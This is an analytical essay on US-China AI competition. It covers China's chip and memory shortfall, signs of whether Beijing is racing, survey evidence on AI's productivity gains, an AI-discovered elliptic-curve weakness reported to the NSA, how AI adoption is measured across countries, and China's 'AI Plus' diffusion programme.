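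The same unevenness is some evidence against wholesale theft. A lab that stole a frontier model's weights would get all of its abilities, including those its developer had tried to hide from users. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and warn that others may have gone undetected. Stolen notes or code would be much harder to spot than stolen weights, so theft could have made anything from a trivial to a substantial contribution.

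Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Arbel and Tokson list poaching researchers among the ways AI knowledge spreads, but they don't estimate its effect. Poaching probably helps American companies keep up with one another more than it helps China, since moving between two labs in San Francisco is easier than moving from San Francisco to Beijing.

Arbel and Tokson's best counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. The leading countries have stayed ahead in both for decades because the work takes enormous factories and practical skill that can't be learned from papers. AI models are much easier to copy than either, but the chips they run on are not much easier.

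### The shortage of chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts that at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Comparing single sites leaves out chips elsewhere in China and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, but it shows how large a training run each country could carry out in one place.

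Huawei can't make up the difference soon because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. Anthropic cites a much higher figure for Huawei, 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, but even that would leave Nvidia with 25 times as much.

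The software for Chinese chips is also unreliable and badly documented. In *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot rents its computing power and favours overseas providers. New American licensing rules could close off that supply. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely.

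Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to 12 months before the next model arrives and averages nine. If a chip shortage slows releases to one a year, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12, only three months more. The average would rise further if the shortage also made each new model weaker.

Chinese companies have found ways to do more with the chips they have. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from further training. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, GLM-5.2 ranks fifth and GLM-5.3 ranks second, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But distilled examples help most in this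 later stage of training, so the method could become less productive as American safeguards against distillation improve.

Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips have begun to power some training as well. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, China can train a large model without Nvidia, though not necessarily one that matches the frontier.

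A country that matches a rival's model may still be unable to run as many copies of it. Suppose two countries have the same model and each copy needs 16 H100s. A site the size of Horinger could run about 5,000 copies, and one the size of Colossus 2 about 72,000. The two countries would score the same on benchmarks, but one would have about 14 times as many AI workers at its largest site for automated research, cyber operations or office work.

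China's chip shortage matters less for winning users abroad. When Airbnb adapts an open-weight Chinese model, the computing doesn't have to happen in China or on Chinese chips. A country with few chips can therefore supply models to much of the world while struggling to serve its own population. The number of copies of an AI a country can run matters much more if AI takes over AI research, as the lead-centric view expects.

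### Whether China is racing

The Chinese government's published priorities favour putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan sets targets for using AI across the economy, and the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign customers come to depend on Chinese technology. China doesn't need the best model to do any of this. According to DW, Chinese companies have built on "good enough" technology because they couldn't get the best chips.

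The companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Companies have reason to say such things even if they don't mean them, because it helps them recruit researchers and attract investors. But Z.ai's plans for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of its current one, are harder to dismiss as publicity. Several Chinese companies do seem to be chasing the frontier. To judge whether the state is chasing it too, how the government handles money, chips and secrets should be better evidence than public statements.

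Spending is the weakest of these signs. The House committees report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the leading developers bear heavy losses. That shows the government wants them to survive and sell cheaply, but it would want the same if it cared only about market share. A state racing to build superintelligence would put its money into a few enormous training sites. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. That is slow for a country in a race, but outsiders can't easily tell whether China isn't racing or just can't get enough chips.

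How China allocates the advanced chips it already has would therefore be better evidence of whether it is racing. If the government were racing, it would probably take chips from cloud companies and provincial data centres and give them to one or two labs. Moonshot, which has built some of China's best models, rents computers from foreign companies and worries about losing access. This is fairly strong evidence that no national crash programme existed in late 2026, or at least that Moonshot wasn't part of one. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips to serve users is harder to interpret, because it spreads AI to more users but could also free Nvidia chips for training.

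Secrecy would be another sign that China is racing, since a government that expected a decisive lead would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best weights. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published theirs. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, point out that open-source technologies would get approval automatically. They add that the rule may have more to do with stopping sales of Chinese start-ups to Western buyers.

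If the ministry dropped that automatic approval and the leading labs stopped publishing weights at about the same time, it would be much more likely that Beijing had begun to treat leading at the frontier as a strategic goal. One company closing its models would be weaker evidence, because it might simply want to be paid. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

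## Does power come from the best model or from wide use?

A longer lead over China would make the United States more powerful only if Americans used the better models. Some uses bring benefits only after much of the economy has changed how it works. Others might need just one laboratory, one government agency and a lot of chips. Supporters of racing for a lead and supporters of spreading AI widely often have different uses in mind, and the evidence for each view differs in kind. Economists have surveyed thousands of firms about AI's effect on output, whereas the best example of power from a few users is a set of mathematical discoveries whose details are still secret.

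### What AI has added to output

Controlled studies find large gains on single tasks. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an assistant built on a GPT model raised their productivity by about 15 percent. Novices gained most, partly because the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents. In a randomised experiment by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, 2026), AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, though a skill gap remained when they worked without it. The narrowing slightly weakens the case for Ding's emphasis on training, since it suggests that AI can make up for some missing schooling.

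Whole firms report much smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives around the end of 2025. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0 percent in 2026. When the economists calculated the 2025 gain from the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and staffing, it came to about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives the overall figure as 0.6 percent for 2025, with 1.8 percent expected for 2026.

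Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gains are larger because revenue arrives late and sales figures don't yet reflect improvements in quality. Executives may also overrate a purchase they approved. Their past sales forecasts have been accurate, but they have much less practice judging how much of a gain came from AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, is even less encouraging. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than half a percent a year.

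American productivity has grown faster in the current business cycle than in the previous one, but AI can't explain all of the improvement, because the current cycle began about three years before ChatGPT came out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous cycle. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters are erratic, and growth over the full year was 2.4 percent. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

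These figures allow a rough check of the executives' forecasts. If AI had added 1.8 percent in 2026, everything else together would have added only about 0.6 percent, far less than in the sluggish years before 2019. More likely, the executives were too hopeful or their firms aren't typical. An AI effect of 0.6 percent is easier to believe, but it would be hard to see in the national statistics, because the December revision to the bureau's November estimate of 2.1 percent growth over the year was half that large.

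Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity over the next decade differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, cited by Baslandze and colleagues, expects a total gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using a similar method, estimate between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, and the top of that range would compound to about 13 percent over ten years. Both forecasts came out before the models of 2026.

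### Why faster tasks can leave the economy much the same

If AI doubled the speed of 20 percent of an economy's work and left the rest unchanged, work that used to take 100 hours would take 80 + 10 = 90. Output per hour would rise by about 11 percent. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about one percentage point to annual growth.

If better models made the same 20 percent of the work ten times as fast, all the work would take 82 hours and output per hour would rise by 22 percent. If people instead used the original models for 40 percent of the work, it would take 80 hours and output per hour would rise by 25 percent. So doubling the share of work that AI speeds up raises output more than making AI five times faster at the tasks it already helps with. The calculation assumes that the economy needs every kind of work in the same proportions as before. The gains would be somewhat larger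 if people bought more of whatever AI made cheaper.

This mostly supports the diffusion-centric view, but a better model may be what lets AI help with the second 20 percent. In that case the frontier matters for output too, though a short lead still adds little. If AI raises annual growth by one percentage point, a country that gets every new model six months late will produce about half a percent less than it otherwise would.

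Reorganising a business also costs money before it brings any in. If a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to spend a year rebuilding its procedures around AI, it produces about 5 percent less in the same number of hours. Its measured productivity falls, even though it has built something valuable. National accounts count purchased software as investment but mostly leave out this internal work. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, call the result organisation capital, meaning lasting knowledge of how to work efficiently in a particular firm. They trace AI's productivity gains to this capital, and especially to the employees with AI skills who help build it. If they are right, a rival that steals a model does not get the organisation capital behind those gains.

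More than 40 percent of the companies in the American survey had not invested in AI in 2025. Their reasons partly support both views. Forty-two percent considered the technology too immature, which better models could fix, but 36 percent said their workers weren't trained to use it, a problem that might remain even if the models improved.

### A discovery that needed very few users

Intelligence agencies can benefit from a new capability before it is widely used. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, even though others may be listening. Two common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to reverse. Anyone who found a mathematical shortcut for reversing them could threaten every system that used the method, however carefully its owner set it up.

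In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to improve attacks on a new signature scheme and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. But on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which makes and breaks codes for the government, announced that frontier companies had disclosed weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but they named no algorithm. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the flaw is in a weaker version of the elliptic-curve method and can be exploited without a quantum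 computer.

Nobody has publicly shown that the flaw can be used to read protected messages. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. The NSA called the danger "a significant threat" in its own notice, but in a separate statement the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief (2026).

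The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request for a pause and says it's unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

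This is the best evidence so far for the lead-centric view of power. An intelligence agency with a working attack could read messages it had intercepted years earlier, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data for this purpose. No hospital or factory would have to change anything first. The agency would still need a lot of chips and an interception network that takes decades to build, so a country with only the best model would gain much less. The agency would also need the company's cooperation. The American government learned of these weaknesses because private firms chose to report them.

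The lead may have been short. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) says Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. But both companies are American and have similar resources, so this is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese laboratory could do it. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* quotes Amodei as saying in 2023 that a state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's weights if it made this its top priority. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have since tightened security around their most capable models.

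Defending against such an attack depends almost entirely on wide adoption of post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. The NSA tells operators of national security systems to list every place they use the old methods, require the new ones in purchasing contracts, and replace equipment they can't update. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. If a Chinese laboratory found the weakness that long after Anthropic did, it would do so in about May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, roughly in time. A hospital that took until the end of 2029 would be exposed for more than two and a half years.

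Early warning is therefore one of the more useful things a frontier lead can provide, but its value depends on how quickly ordinary organisations act on it. They may have to switch algorithms more than once. The signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview weakened in July was designed for the post-quantum era, although the companies say their latest findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards. The NSA wants new systems to have enough processing power and memory to switch algorithms again.

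### Armed forces

For most military uses, budgets and organisation seem to determine how fast armed forces adopt AI. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. In his view, armed forces gain more from working out how to use a new technology than from getting it first or having the best version. Ukraine, for example, spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. The budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since armed forces that are slow to change might spend little on AI even if a better model would help them a lot. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, because it has none of the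 logistics of physical war, so model quality probably matters most there.

### Power that needs wide use, and power that may not

The cases can be sorted roughly by how many organisations have to change before a country gains anything. Thousands of firms have to change to raise economic output and the tax revenue that pays for most other kinds of power. Large conventional forces have to retrain many units. Resilience requires changes at almost every organisation, including the small hospitals and local agencies that tend to change last. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

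Codebreaking and cyberattacks need far fewer people. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Automated AI research also needs few people, because a single company can do it with its own chips. New weapons fall in between, since a small team might design one but couldn't manufacture it or fight with it alone.

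Breaking one code gives a temporary advantage, because defenders eventually replace it. The lead-centric view holds only if the leading model keeps finding new weaknesses faster than rivals can find or fix them. It would be strong evidence against this view if competing laboratories keep reproducing such discoveries within weeks and defenders usually finish their repairs before anyone attacks. The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence, because a government that could read its rivals' messages would try hard to hide that ability. Britain kept its wartime reading of German codes secret for almost 30 years.

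The diffusion-centric view would be seriously weakened if one state used unreleased models to break into its rivals' systems for a year or more, and even rivals that used AI widely couldn't keep it out. Its supporters also expect firms with the same model to get very different results depending on how well they reorganise. They would have to reconsider if firms that only bought the newest model did as well as those that had spent years changing how they work.

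## Measuring how widely countries use AI

Published figures on how many people use AI differ widely. China's official count, from the China Internet Network Information Center, put the number of generative AI users at 515 million in June 2025. Microsoft's estimate for that half-year works out to about 150 million. The diffusion-centric view is hard to test when estimates of such a basic number differ by a factor of three.

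AI use is hard to measure partly because "using AI" can mean several things. Suppose that 60 of a firm's 100 employees have tried a chatbot, 35 used one last month and ten use one every day. The firm has also rebuilt its invoicing around an AI system. A researcher could truthfully report its adoption rate as 60, 35 or 10 percent, while a business survey would count it as one firm that uses AI. Its computing bill would show how intensively it uses AI, and its staff's skills and internet connection would show its capacity to use more. Ding and others on the diffusion-centric side care most about changes like the rebuilt invoicing, which are the hardest to count.

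### Counting people

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted international figures. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The measure doesn't distinguish people who used AI once in the three months from people who use it all day. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), Microsoft starts from anonymised data on more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for other devices and operating systems, internet access and population.

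By this measure, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the United States 21st with 33.0 percent. China had 16.4 percent in the first quarter, ranking around 69th of 147 economies, level with Guatemala and Peru.

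Microsoft also describes a widening gap between rich and poor countries, which is correct in percentage points. Between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, AI use rose from 22.9 to 28.8 percent in the "Global North" and from 13.1 to 16.2 percent in the "Global South". But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

The estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), they cover only certain websites and apps and leave out AI features inside other software, such as office programs. Countries with too little data get a regional average. In Microsoft's table, twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, have identical figures in all three periods.

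Estimates of AI use in South Korea depend heavily on the method. Microsoft estimated that 40.6 percent of working-age South Koreans used AI in the second quarter. *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* (송, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 workers in August and September and found that 66.5 percent used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 43 percent in the United States. About 70 percent of working-age Koreans have jobs, so these workers alone would make up about 47 percent of the working-age population. Use was growing by 3.5 percentage points a quarter, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from AI use that Microsoft can't detect, or from people overstating their use in surveys. Both sources put South Korea ahead of the United States, so that ranking is more reliable than either estimate.

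### Why company data miss China

Microsoft's figure for China rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest rise of any economy in its table. Microsoft probably can't see much of the AI use there, since use is unlikely to have nearly stopped growing in a country with so many cheap domestic models. Our World in Data warns that coverage is limited in parts of China, as well as in Russia and Iran. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, so American data are weakest in some of the places where the most popular Chinese models are used most.

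The official Chinese count has the opposite bias. It had reached 602 million people by December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population. The agency includes children from the age of six and relies on self-reports, and the government has an interest in a large number because it has set targets for AI use. The true share of regular users probably lies between Microsoft's figure and the official one, a range wide enough that China could be far behind the United States or ahead of it.

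### A usage index by hand

Anthropic measures use of its own model, Claude, so it can count conversations as well as people. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025) describes how the company analysed a million conversations from August 2025. Its index for a country is

share of Claude usage ÷ share of working-age population

A country scores 1 if its share of Claude usage equals its share of the working-age people in the countries Anthropic compared. India had about 7.2 percent of the usage and about 27 percent of the working-age people, so Anthropic reported a score of 0.27 (7.2 divided by 27). Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9 and Nigeria 0.2.

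India's share of the population looks high because the comparison excludes China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. China has about as many working-age people as India, so adding it with no usage would cut India's population share to about 21 percent and raise India's score to 0.34, without any change in India's usage.

The index also gives very different results from a simple total. In January 2026, Anthropic listed the United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea as the countries that used Claude most. India was second in total use but far below average per person. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by the June edition Australia ranked first per person, at more than six times what its population would predict. Data from a single company can't show whether this is because Australians use a lot of AI or because they prefer Claude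 to ChatGPT.

### Counting firms

Business surveys get closer to economic use, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked instead about AI in any business function, the figure rose to about 17 percent within a few weeks, too quickly for adoption alone to explain the increase.

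The bureau's headline figure also counts every firm equally. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and don't use AI, while a tenth has 910 employees and does. Then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 91 percent of the workers. This helps explain why the Census figure is so much lower than the one from the survey of almost 6,000 executives, in which about 70 percent of firms said they used AI.

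Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys only firms with at least ten employees. It found that 20 percent of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau includes much smaller firms, so Eurostat's figure doesn't show that European businesses use AI more than American ones.

Eurostat's figures are safer to compare within Europe, and they rank countries there differently from Microsoft's. Denmark had the highest share of firms using AI in both years, with 42 percent in 2025, but Microsoft ranked it 22nd in the world for individual use, just behind the United States. France was fifth on Microsoft's list, yet only about 10 percent of its firms used AI in 2024, below the European average. A country can evidently have many people who use chatbots but few firms that use AI, or the reverse.

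### The capacity to adopt

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measures how ready a country is to adopt AI. It rates 174 economies from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. In the 2024 edition, Singapore came first with 0.80. The index is useful for identifying obstacles to adoption, but it doesn't measure use, so a country could score well even if its offices and factories haven't adopted AI.

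The table compares three countries on these measures. The first row uses Microsoft's estimates for early 2025, the second its estimates for early 2026, and the third Anthropic's index from September 2025.

| Measure | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI users | 58 million | 150 million | Under 3 million |
| Share of working-age people using AI | 31.3% (21st) | 16.4% (about 69th) | 63.4% (2nd) |
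| Claude use relative to population | About 3.6 | No data | 4.6 |
| Preparedness score | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Singapore leads in every comparison except the total number of people who use AI. A government comparing itself with a rival therefore needs totals as well as rates per person.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a *diffusion deficit* when it is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. To look for one in China, he took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, and split its indicators into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

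| Average world ranking | Innovation indicators | Diffusion indicators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 places |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 places |

The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation. This may be partly because some innovation indicators favour big countries. A country of 1.4 billion people is more likely to have three outstanding universities than a country of 6 million, while small, rich countries often do best on averages across all firms. Comparing China with the United States, another big country, removes some of this bias, and China still drops about 18 places more.

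Ding also cited China's rank of 83rd on an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Only 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding accepted that China had spread some technologies very well, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he thought they were exceptions.

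Nearly all of these data predate ChatGPT, and the newer evidence is mixed. China's preparedness score is still consistent with Ding's view. The country's official user count doesn't refute him, because chatbots are a consumer technology, like the mobile payments he had already set aside. The same goes for many of Culbreth's examples, such as shops where customers pay by smiling at a camera. Culbreth quotes Kyle Chan on China's delivery robots and robot waiters, which Chan says are not yet very widespread.

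Factory robots are a bigger problem for Ding's argument. He listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but China installed more than half of the world's new ones in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China's manufacturing sector is enormous, so a high total doesn't show that the typical factory is well automated, but it does make a general claim of slow adoption harder to defend.

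China has also become better at innovation. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that its language models trailed by "years, not months", and the gap has since averaged about seven months. China's diffusion deficit would therefore have grown if its diffusion capacity had stayed the same. I think the deficit has probably shrunk in manufacturing but may well persist among small service businesses. Repeating Ding's calculation with a current edition of the index would help, but a survey of Chinese firms that used the Census Bureau's questions would help more.

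### Fitting a curve to early data

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The *logistic curve* describes this pattern:

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when use reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth rate. The ratio of current users to people who will adopt later is 1 to 9 at 10 percent of the ceiling and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. Because this ratio grows exponentially at rate k, going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k years.

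Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years. Microsoft put the share of the world's working-age people using AI at 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025. If 2 percent had used it by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and everyone will eventually use it, the logistic growth rate k is about 0.9 per year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about five years, and the world would reach 90 percent in late 2029.

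Over roughly the next year, use rose only from 15.1 to 18.8 percent, which gives a k of about 0.26. At that rate, the same rise would take 17 years, and the world would reach 90 percent in about 2040. So a forecaster can predict fast or slow adoption of the same technology by choosing which years to start from.

The ceiling is just as uncertain. American use rose from 26.3 to 33.0 percent in about a year. Each curve in this table passes through both figures and comes within two points of Microsoft's estimates in between:

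| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate k | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Share using AI in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 5 years | 40% |
| 70% | 0.39 | 11 years | 57% |
| 100% | 0.32 | 14 years | 64% |

The curve that levels off first also does so at the lowest level, because it implies that most people who will ever use AI already do. A few more years of data will separate these curves. Until then, claims that the early figures prove a rapid or a gradual spread rest mostly on an assumption about which curve is right.

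A simple curve also leaves out improvements in the product. South Korean use rose from 25.9 to 40.6 percent in a year, more than twice the American increase. Microsoft links part of the rise to GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. Progress at the frontier can therefore speed up diffusion. This supports the lead-centric side, except that South Korea benefited without building the model.

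### Telling shallow use from productive use

Even a perfect count of users would leave out much of what matters to the diffusion-centric view. Singapore has nearly the highest share of users in the world, but only 24 percent of its AI users think the leaders at their workplace clearly agree on an AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26 percent, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). This is only an opinion survey, but it suggests that workers have adopted AI faster than their employers.

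Measures of activity can mislead too. Microsoft reports that GitHub, its platform for sharing code, handled 2.3 million code changes associated with AI agents in March 2026, 28 times as many as ten months earlier. That count surely includes both code that runs useful products and code that nobody will open again.

Anthropic offers a better example of how to measure depth, though it is not a typical employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. That ratio alone is weak evidence of depth, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. But Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. The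 company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Following the same people helps rule out the possibility that the best workers adopted AI first, although growing experience may also have raised their output.

National statistics offices could do something similar with firms, asking the same businesses every year what share of working hours involves AI, which processes they have redesigned around it, and how much finished work each employee produces. They could check the answers against spending on computing, since Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) finds that more valuable tasks tend to use more computing. They could also identify a good deal of shallow use by asking which parts of the business would stop if the AI were switched off tomorrow.

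## Government programmes that push adoption

Governments that want faster AI adoption tend to set targets for things they can count, such as pilot projects, because it is much harder to find out which parts of a firm could not run without AI. They also buy AI for their own offices, subsidise computing, train people, share data and let firms test new uses under looser rules. China uses nearly all of these tools in one programme, "AI Plus", which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued in August 2025.

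### What AI Plus aims for

The name stands for AI plus a particular industry, such as manufacturing or health care, and copies the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015. The State Council chose six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy".

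China's plan sets a 90 percent target for the penetration of smart devices and agents, which is much narrower than the whole economy. The State Council doesn't define penetration, but its examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones, home appliances and wearables. Singer (2025) predicts in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that the plan won't work.

A target like this could reward superficial use. Suppose people replace a third of all phones each year, regardless of age, and every new phone counts as an AI device. Then 70 percent of phones would count after three years and 91 percent after six, even if no office or factory had changed how it worked.

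Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, doesn't think officials will treat the numbers as literal goals. *China's next five-year bet on AI* describes them as signals to party officials and firms about where to direct their effort. The more detailed goals come from ministries and provinces.

### How the plan reaches a factory

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that an American law would normally specify who must do what and with how much money. China's State Council instead announces a priority and lists hundreds of things that might help. Local officials know that doing something about AI will improve their chances of promotion, and companies expect subsidies to follow. Sheehan calls this way of making policy "call-and-response".

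The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, coordinates the programme, and other ministries write plans for single sectors. The manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for the government to select 1,000 model companies. In June 2026 the commerce ministry and seven other departments issued a plan for consumption that relies on subsidies, financing and investment funds, according to Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People*. A software plan followed in October, with the aim of having AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, as *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reports.

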